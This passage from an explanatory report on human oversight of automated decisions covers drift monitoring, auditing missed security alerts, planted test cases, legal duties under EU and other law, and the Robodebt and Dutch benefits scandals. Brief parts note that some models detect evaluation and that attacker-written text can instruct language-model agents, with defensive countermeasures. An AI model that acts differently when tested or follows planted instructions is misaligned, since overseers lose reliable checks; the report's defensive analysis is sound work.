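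| Compliance | Compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators | Audit findings, reports of harm, use outside the approved purpose | At scheduled audits and after serious incidents | Require retraining, impose sanctions or withdraw certification |

The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar and has so far been used mainly on paper, to find gaps in oversight. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for a hiring system, they saw that two people were formally responsible for the same oversight, so each might leave it to the other. They did not measure whether organisations that use the framework catch more errors.

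Real-time oversight also covers only the cases that a person sees. In the simplified security centre, nobody sees the 99% of alerts that the filter closes, so systemic oversight is the only protection against mistakes among them. Hospitals that let AI clear chest X-rays on its own are in the same position. Nash and colleagues point out that these hospitals lose the usual audits of discrepancies between reports, and that staff rarely report medical device errors.

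### Drift

Drift is a change in data or surroundings that makes a system perform differently from when its owners tested it. New equipment can cause drift, which is why Kelly and colleagues had to reset their thresholds in the NHS study. Drift can also happen when the same input comes to mean something different. For example, if attackers start using the same remote-support program as a company's staff, the program running becomes stronger evidence of an attack, even if it runs no more often than before.

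The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, has published one of the few practical accounts of looking for such changes. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic monitors 17 of its own imaging programs, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Many of its findings were mundane. Two programs stopped running because images no longer reached them. In one case somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan, and in the other the hospital had changed its computer systems. A weekly email listing the number of runs was enough to reveal both failures.

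A third problem took longer to find. A program that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more often each month through much of 2024, but its running average failure rate stayed below 5% because earlier months had been better. Specialists reported the failures one at a time, and each looked unique. Only the annual review showed that most came from the larger images and thinner slices of a new kind of CT scanner. When the program failed, specialists outlined the arteries by hand, and the median time per case rose from 19 minutes to 44. A monitor should therefore compare the latest month with earlier months and break the results down by equipment.

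One remedy for differences between machines is to give each type its own threshold. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, this cut the number of mammograms an AI flagged by nearly a third. The AI still sent at least twice as many cases to the radiologists' case conferences as ordinary screening did.

The Mayo failures were relatively easy to count because the software produced nothing. A program that runs normally and gives a wrong answer is harder to catch. The usual approach is to watch the inputs, for example with the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far a distribution has moved:

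PSI = sum over all groups of (share now − share before) × ln(share now ÷ share before)

Suppose a newer X-ray machine produced 10% of a clinic's images during testing and now produces 30%. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.27, and by a common rule of thumb anything over 0.25 is a large shift.

Such monitors also raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that the PSI often gave false alarms when it had fewer than about 200 cases. Standard statistical tests did better with small samples but raised a moderate number of false alarms at every sample size. A team that tests 50 inputs every day at the usual 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a day, and will soon stop reading them.

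Standard monitors can also miss a real drop in performance. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually altered one of the relationships that generated its data. The share of flagged cases that were real dropped substantially, but the monitors did not reliably raise an alarm because each input still looked normal by itself.

Models that keep learning while they run are also harder to monitor. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) paired such models with monitors that wait for errors to accumulate. The models' gradual updates absorbed 98.6% of the temporary rise in errors, often before a monitor could react. This is harmless if the model has learned correctly, but if it learns from analysts who all overlook the same new attack, its measured error rate will recover while it keeps missing the attack. The Sophos filter could fail in this way.

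### Why the queue can look normal

The number of alerts in the queue is the easiest thing to monitor, but it is almost no help in detecting misses. The simplified centre's filter normally escalates about 505 alerts a day, of which 4.85 are real. If its sensitivity fell from 97% to 50% and its specificity stayed the same, it would still escalate about 502 alerts a day, but its misses would rise from one a week to 17 or 18.

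Nobody would notice a difference of two alerts in the daily count. A control chart, which the Mayo team also uses, marks the range in which a number normally varies, often three standard deviations either side of the average. If the daily count varies only by chance, its standard deviation is about √505, or 22, so the normal range would be about 440 to 570. The count would stay within that range even if the filter missed every attack. If the team always reads the 500 highest-scoring alerts, the count never changes.

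Analysts would confirm about half as many attacks as before, which is a better warning sign, but a month with fewer attacks could produce the same drop.

### Auditing the closed alerts

The obvious solution is to check a random sample of the 49,500 or so alerts that the simplified centre's filter closes each day, of which about one a week is real. If analysts check 500 a day, the expected number of misses in their sample is about 0.0015 a day. The chance of seeing at least one after t days is:

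1 − e^(−0.0015 × t)

The chance of seeing a miss reaches 95% after about 1,980 days (more than five years). By then the checks, which would double the analysts' work, would have cost about $20 million at $20 each. Even if the filter's sensitivity fell to 50%, the centre would need about four months for a 95% chance of seeing a miss. The filter would have missed about 300 attacks in that time.

*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) gives the general reason. To measure a share G with a standard error of w, a tester needs roughly this many labelled cases:

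- for overall accuracy: G × (1 − G) ÷ w²
- for sensitivity: G × (1 − G) ÷ (w² × base rate)

The centre could measure an accuracy of 99% with a standard error of one percentage point by checking about 100 alerts. Measuring a sensitivity of 97% with the same precision would take 2.9 million, because only one alert in 10,000 can be used to measure sensitivity. A random audit of a few hundred closed alerts may look thorough in a report to the board, but it is far too small to measure sensitivity this precisely.

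### Better ways to find misses

**Planted test cases** avoid the problem because the centre knows the answers in advance. Suppose it stages five attacks a day that are as hard to detect as real ones. A filter whose sensitivity has fallen to 50% has an 81% chance of missing at least two on the first day. A filter that still works at 97% would miss that many on less than 1% of days, or about three days a year. The centre therefore learns more about the filter's sensitivity from five planted cases in a day than from 500 random checks in months.

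The planted cases should start at the sensors, so that they also reveal broken connections like those at Mayo. They should also change regularly and resemble ordinary traffic. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST.

**Sampling near the threshold** helps audits find more misses for the same work. If half of all misses are among the 1,000 highest-scoring closed alerts, checking 100 of those a day gives a 95% chance of seeing a miss within about 13 months. That is slow, but five times as fast as the random audit, with a fifth of the work. Banking supervisors expect such checks. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), US examiners test transactions below the alert threshold, and regulators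 have taken action against banks that let the number of available staff determine the results. A small random sample from the rest is worth keeping, since a new kind of attack may score very low.

An AI agent may not produce a useful score, but its search record can help analysts choose which decisions to check. Tsegai and colleagues report that AIDA, their redesigned agent system, had at least one search return no results on ten of the 225 attack alerts. It wrongly closed four of those ten and three of the other 215. A centre with a similar agent could have analysts recheck any alert the agent closes after an empty search, although ten cases is a small basis for a rule.

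A second detector can find attacks that the filter closed and help estimate how many there are. Suppose the second detector finds 40 real attacks in three months, and the filter had escalated 36 of them. The filter's sensitivity is then about 90%, provided that the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated. If they tend to miss the same attacks, the estimate is too high.

Detectors built on the same model and data probably share blind spots. All five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared missed the same 26 attack alerts. AIDA, which uses the same language model but searches differently, caught 23 of them. Changing the search method can therefore help, but using a different source of data is safer. For example, a detector that reads network traffic could check one that reads the logs of individual computers.

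**Following outcomes** means working back from known harm to the system's earlier decisions. Whenever a customer, another company or a different tool reveals an attack, the centre should search its closed alerts for the machines and accounts involved. The search may find nothing, as it would have for the four Illinois attacks that set off no relevant alert. In that case the sensors missed the attack, and a better filter would not have helped. Hospitals can compare the scans that an AI cleared with later diagnoses. A lack of known harm is still only weak evidence that the filter is working.

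Few organisations seem to combine these methods. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on things like informal feedback and occasional audits.

### Exclusions that nobody removes

Drift comes from outside, but an organisation can also weaken its own filter through years of reasonable adjustments. The usual adjustment is an exclusion, which stops a noisy detection rule from raising alerts in a particular circumstance, such as when the company's backup program is running.

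*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) tracks exclusions through 8,234 revisions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many security products use. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider.

An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. About three-quarters of the removals happened in the first year, and there were hardly any after two years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection for a particular attack technique, so maintainers do not seem to have reviewed the riskiest exclusions first.

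One rule detects programs that load a Windows component used to make backup copies, because ransomware also loads it before encrypting files. Maintainers have given the rule 27 exclusions, and 24 are still in force. The other three were removed only because someone reworded them slightly. One exclusion covers every program in a standard Windows folder, with a comment that users should replace the folder with the specific programs they run. That exclusion has not changed in three and a half years, and if organisations copy the rule without reading it, it won't flag any program in that folder.

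An old exclusion may still be right, since a backup program that was harmless in 2022 may well be harmless now. The counts are also approximate. One of the researchers checked the classification by hand and confirmed 48 of the 58 additions that could be judged. The researchers also list several kinds of narrowing that their method misses, so the true ratio may be higher than 5.4.

Private rule sets may behave differently. A company's own team can know when the company stops using a program and could remove the exclusion the same day, whereas SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations and cannot know when the last of them has stopped. But a company's team may also be busier and keep worse records than a public project, where every change is visible. Companies rarely let researchers see their rules, so there is little evidence either way.

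Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it raises an alert, so an exclusion removes the alerts that would have led someone to reconsider it. This explanation would apply to private rules too. They did not test it, but it fits the pattern of early removals followed by almost none.

The same thing can happen to any filter that people tune in response to complaints about false alarms, including a learned score or an agent's instructions. Analysts complain about false alarms every day, while a miss makes no work until the damage appears, so each adjustment pushes the filter towards flagging less. Performance measures can add to the pressure. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, lists the number of alerts and the share that lead to reports among the figures banks use to judge their monitoring, and a badly chosen exclusion can improve both.

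Ndichu and colleagues found no established, auditable way to feed confirmed false alarms back into detection rules without creating blind spots. Until there is one, a centre can take some simple precautions:

- Give every exclusion an owner, a reason and an expiry date.
- Before approving it, rerun the planted attacks to see whether the rule still catches them, and check whether any other rule covers the same technique.
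- When it expires, run the rule without it for a week with the output hidden from analysts. If the false alarms do not return, delete the exclusion.

A centre with thousands of old exclusions could start by reviewing the broad ones that an attacker could easily match. Among the file locations and names in SigmaHQ's exclusions, 12.3% are broad and open to programs without special privileges. Another 18.4% are narrow and in protected places, and can probably be left alone.

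### Input that an adversary can shape

Attackers control some of the machines that produce a security centre's data, and money launderers decide how to split up payments, so both can try to make harmful activity look harmless. According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, Uetz and colleagues showed that attackers could evade nearly half of a set of widely used detection rules in a real company's network.

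Language models add another vulnerability, because an attacker may have written some of the text they read. The attacker can use that text to offer an innocent explanation, like the cover stories in Canale's simulation, or to give the model an instruction.

Attackers can also target the people who oversee the system. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) includes bribery, threats and manipulated explanations among the dangers. Its countermeasures include encrypted connections, intrusion detection, staff training and staged attacks on every part of the system. These are sensible, but they come from a systematic analysis of threats rather than an experiment measuring how well each one works.

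Few safeguards have had their effect measured. Canale's results for limits on which alerts the model could close cover missed attacks in general, so they do not show how well those limits protect against planted text. The benefit of fixed permissions is more predictable, because they still apply when planted text has misled the agent.

A centre can measure its exposure by adding misleading text to some of its planted cases and comparing the results with those from otherwise identical cases. It can also require an agent to find evidence from a source that the attacker probably does not control before closing an alert. For example, if a program's own description includes a claim that the maintenance team approved it, the agent should look for the approval in the team's records. If the agent finds an instruction to give a particular verdict, it should escalate the alert.

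### When to stop, and who decides

Monitoring is useful only if a bad result leads to action. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe wanted thresholds that trigger a review or correction, and said it was often unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that monitoring have an owner and "stop rules". The simplified centre might use these:

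| Trigger | Immediate action | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| A planted case never reaches the filter | Switch to the backup filter and trace the fault | Any analyst on duty |
| The filter misses two of the day's five planted attacks | Use the backup filter for the affected kinds of alert | The shift leader |
| A real attack comes to light, and the filter had closed all its alerts | Stop closing that kind of alert automatically until someone has explained the miss | The shift leader |
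| Planted text appears to have changed an agent's verdict | Let the agent gather evidence but not close alerts or act | Any analyst on duty |
| The vendor releases a new version of the model | Keep the old version while the new one runs in shadow | The head of the centre |

Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. An analyst who sees something dangerous at 3 a.m. should be able to stop it without a manager's permission, and should not be punished for an honest mistake. Restarting can wait for the head of the centre, who should first see the cause and new test results. If the centre released the system in stages, it can go back one stage. The person who decides should not have a budget or bonus that depends on keeping the system on.

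A partial stop is often enough. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a clinical lead who suspends an AI only for the affected conditions, then informs the technical team and the vendor. Similarly, the Mayo team stopped sending the largest images and thinnest slices to the failing program but kept using it for the rest.

However, a full return to human review may be impossible. If the simplified centre switched off its filter and its analysts read 500 random alerts out of 50,000, they would see one real alert every 20 days. Even a filter whose sensitivity had fallen to 50% would show them two or three a day. The centre therefore needs a simpler backup, such as its old rules with the alerts ranked by number, and should test it with the same planted cases. A breast screening programme can go back to two human readers only if it still employs enough of them.

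## Who answers for the decision: legal duties and redress

Monitoring mostly protects people in future cases. It does little for a customer whose account the bank has already frozen, or a patient whose cancer the software has already missed. They depend on the law to find out how the organisation reached its decision and to get it changed. Many of the relevant rules apply only if no person took part in the decision, so the quality of human review also matters legally.

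### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under other EU safety laws. Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a German regulator's guide, gives medical devices as an example. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, if that use appears in a list called Annex III. This is how the main systems in this field fare:

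| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that reads mammograms or chest X-rays | Yes, if an outside body must assess the device | Medical device |
| Cardiac arrest alerts in an emergency call centre | Probably | Annex III covers the evaluation of emergency calls |
| Flagging benefit claims for possible fraud | Yes | A flag can delay or stop someone's benefits |
| AI that triggers a safe stop at a waterworks | Yes, if the state has designated the operator as critical | Safety component |
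| Forecasting electricity demand | No | No direct safety function |
| Filtering a security centre's alerts | No | Used solely for cybersecurity |
| Detecting payment fraud at a bank | Generally no | Not in Annex III, which also exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring |

The Act does not cover military systems. William Fry, an Irish law firm, points out that the fraud exemption does not extend to AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance.

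Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so a vendor cannot escape that class just by adding a human reviewer. The draft has exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as translating an application, unless the system profiles people. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules either, because agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose count as one system.

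The draft's examples for power grids are harder to follow. It classes an AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it warns the control centre of a coming outage so that operators can switch loads. Both systems find anomalies and leave the action to a person. The draft exempts the outage warning because it is only one precaution among several and the grid can operate safely without it. It adds that a wrong warning does not itself create an outage. That addresses false alarms but not failures to warn, and in the Ohio blackout of 2003 the problem was that alarms never appeared.

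The cybersecurity exclusion has a similar weakness. A power company's alert filter falls outside the high-risk class even though a missed attack could cut off a city's power. A tool that can also disconnect control equipment is harder to classify. An amendment in July 2026 confirmed that an AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

### The new dates

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date did not move, so a vendor who says the Act already applies is only partly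 right.

A builder that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For systems sold to private buyers, the exemption discourages builders from changing an old design, even when drift may require a redesign.

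### What builders and users must do

*Article 14*, the European Commission's official online text, sets out the duties of builders. A builder must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, override the system and stop it in a safe state.

A reviewer who is aware of automation bias can still accept a wrong recommendation. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but it doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch. It is more specific about identifying people remotely, for instance by their faces: two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

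The organisation that uses the system has its own duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must:

- follow the builder's instructions, and give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the system, and suspend it and report the problem if there is reason to think that it poses a risk
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months
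- tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists a decision about them.

Six months is too short a time to keep logs for many uses. A breast cancer that an AI missed may not be found until the next screening, two or three years later, and the clinic will need the log then. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the evidence of human oversight consists of a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened. An organisation chart does not prove that oversight is happening.

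### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018, whether or not a system uses AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is automatically refusing someone a loan online. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side and contest the decision.

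The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every case. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the company cited trade secrecy and gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision.

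The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise customers could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the scoring company would not formally have made a decision. In 2025, in a case about a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

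The SCHUFA ruling affects both sellers and buyers of recommendations. If banks nearly always freeze an account when a vendor's fraud score passes 90, the vendor may be making automated decisions, whatever its contract says. The rate at which staff depart from the score is therefore useful evidence. A low rate isn't proof of blind approval, but an organisation that has never measured it will find it hard to show that its staff really make the decisions.

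### Britain and the United States

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally lets organisations automate significant decisions, but it keeps the strict limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that means. The Act changes little for hospitals, whose data are mostly sensitive, but gives banks more freedom to automate if they run a proper appeals process.

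The United States has no general federal right of this kind, only narrower rules. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 1970, the government has had to offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require many businesses to offer notice, access and in some cases an opt-out for automated decisions. Human involvement counts under these rules only if the person can interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. That is a better test than "meaningful", but the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks and hospitals hold.

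The main change for banks in 2026 was the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued in April with two other regulators. It replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The new guidance still recommends independent testing, ongoing monitoring and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough standing to get a model changed. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

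The guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing fast. It also excludes simple rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. A learned score like the one at Sophos would be covered if a bank used one, but an agent that investigates alerts would not. TD Bank's fixed thresholds might not be covered either, although the laws the bank broke still apply. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including agents. Until they go further, banks will have the least specific guidance on generative AI and agents, which they have also tested the least.

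### Robodebt

A clear example of what happens when redress fails is the scheme later known as Robodebt, which the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to claim back welfare payments. The scheme was automated but did not use AI. Its software compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with the annual income on their tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not supply other evidence, the software divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

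Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so the calculation failed for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the software calculates that the student was entitled to only A$100 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this creates a debt of A$5,200, even though the student owes nothing.

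Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches, could ask employers for payslip details, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt removed most of that checking, and at its peak the agency was starting about 20,000 cases a week. Under the scheme, a mismatch that had been a reason to investigate became a debt unless the person objected.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. The law required the government to establish that a debt existed, but in practice people had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips several years old from employers that had closed. Some never received the letters because they had moved.

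From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal rejected debts based on averaging alone, but the agency kept using the method for other people. It did not challenge the rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have been public and binding. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$750 million. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

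In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to ministers left out the need to change the law. The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and independent scrutiny of the rules in the software.

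A law limited to AI would probably not have covered Robodebt. The EU's AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing annual income by 26. Article 22 of the GDPR would have been relevant, because it covers automated decisions whether or not they use AI. Organisations should also apply their safeguards to simple software when the consequences are serious.

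### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, staff still checked claims, and the harm was just as severe. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, mostly during the 2010s, and demanded back years of childcare benefits, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to choose which claims staff should check. Its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the staff who reviewed high-scoring claims got no information on why the score was high.

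The model was only part of the problem, because the law was harsh, officials applied it harshly, and for years the highest administrative court backed them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The staff's review was weak because someone who knows only that a family is "high risk" has nothing to check and may start looking for something wrong. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that flags benefit claims for investigation would now be high-risk even when a caseworker makes the decision.

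### Does requiring human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, argues that laws requiring human oversight wrongly assume that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green compared what 41 policies expected of human overseers with the evidence on how people behave, and found that people mostly could not do what the policies asked.

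Green's more troubling point is that such a rule can do harm even when everyone follows it. A government can justify using a flawed algorithm that it could not otherwise defend by promising that a person will check each result. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the result, who may have had neither the time nor the information to object. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

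Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review that evidence.

One reply is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes safeguards, such as requiring them to give reasons, limiting their terms and having others check their work. This is compatible with Green's proposal, since an agency could test these safeguards before relying on them.

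Another reply is that people value a human decision for reasons besides accuracy, such as being heard by someone who can make an exception. This is a good argument for appeals but a weaker one for routine approval, where the reviewer usually never hears from the person affected. An appeal also brings in new evidence. An officer assigned to approve each Robodebt notice would have seen the same averaged income that the software used, while an officer hearing an appeal would have seen the payslips. Green's criticism applies much more strongly to routine approval than to appeals.

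Requiring proof that reviewers catch errors takes time, and the existing human process may be worse than the new system. A hospital with a long backlog also harms patients by waiting. But the test can be simple. An agency can use planted errors to test reviewers before the system enters service, as well as afterwards. If they miss most of the errors, the agency should not be allowed to count their approval as a safeguard. It might still have good reason to use the system, but it would have to defend the system's own error rate.

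### Records that let people contest a decision

Nobody can contest a decision effectively if the organisation cannot reconstruct it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain that runs from the source data to the action and its effects. For a bank that holds a customer's payment, the record might look like this:

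| Record | Example | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | £4,800 to a new payee, and the customer's last 12 months of payments | Whether the data were right |
| System version | Fraud model 3.2, with the rules in force on 4 May | Whether the same fault affected other customers |
| Score and threshold | Score 0.91, hold above 0.85, threshold set by the head of fraud | Whether the bank followed its own rule, and who chose it |
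| Reviewer's action and reason | Analyst upheld the hold after 40 seconds: "new payee" | Whether a person examined the case |
| Notice and outcome | Customer told at 14:10, payment released next day after seeing an invoice | Whether the appeal worked |

The record has to contain the input values the system used at the time. If the bank stores only a link to the customer's file, later corrections will hide the error. The record should also show where each value came from. An entry reading "fortnightly income: A$1,000, calculated as annual income ÷ 26" would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt to anyone who read it.

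With an agent, the record needs to include the searches it ran and what each one returned, even if a search failed or found nothing. Darapaneni and colleagues would also log each time one agent hands work to another. A language model may give a different answer when rerun, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that was used, so the organisation has to save the original output. An agent's explanation of its verdict is worth keeping but doesn't replace the log, because it may not match what the agent did.

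Closed cases need records too, since they include the misses. At one kilobyte per alert, records of the simplified centre's 50,000 alerts a day would take up only about 18 gigabytes a year. Storing full inputs would take more space, and keeping personal data creates privacy risks, so the organisation should set a deletion date based on how long errors take to surface.

A simple test is to pick ten decisions from a year ago and ask someone who was not involved to explain each one from the record alone. If they can't, a customer's lawyer or a court won't be able to either.

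Sometimes the organisation cannot share the record with the person it concerns. In many countries, a bank commits an offence if it tells a customer that it has reported them for suspected money laundering, and a security team may not want to reveal how it detects attacks. An outside body, such as a regulator or an ombudsman, should then be able to read the full record and order a correction. It should also be able to make the organisation recheck every other case the same fault may have affected, which the tribunal's rulings on Robodebt did not require.
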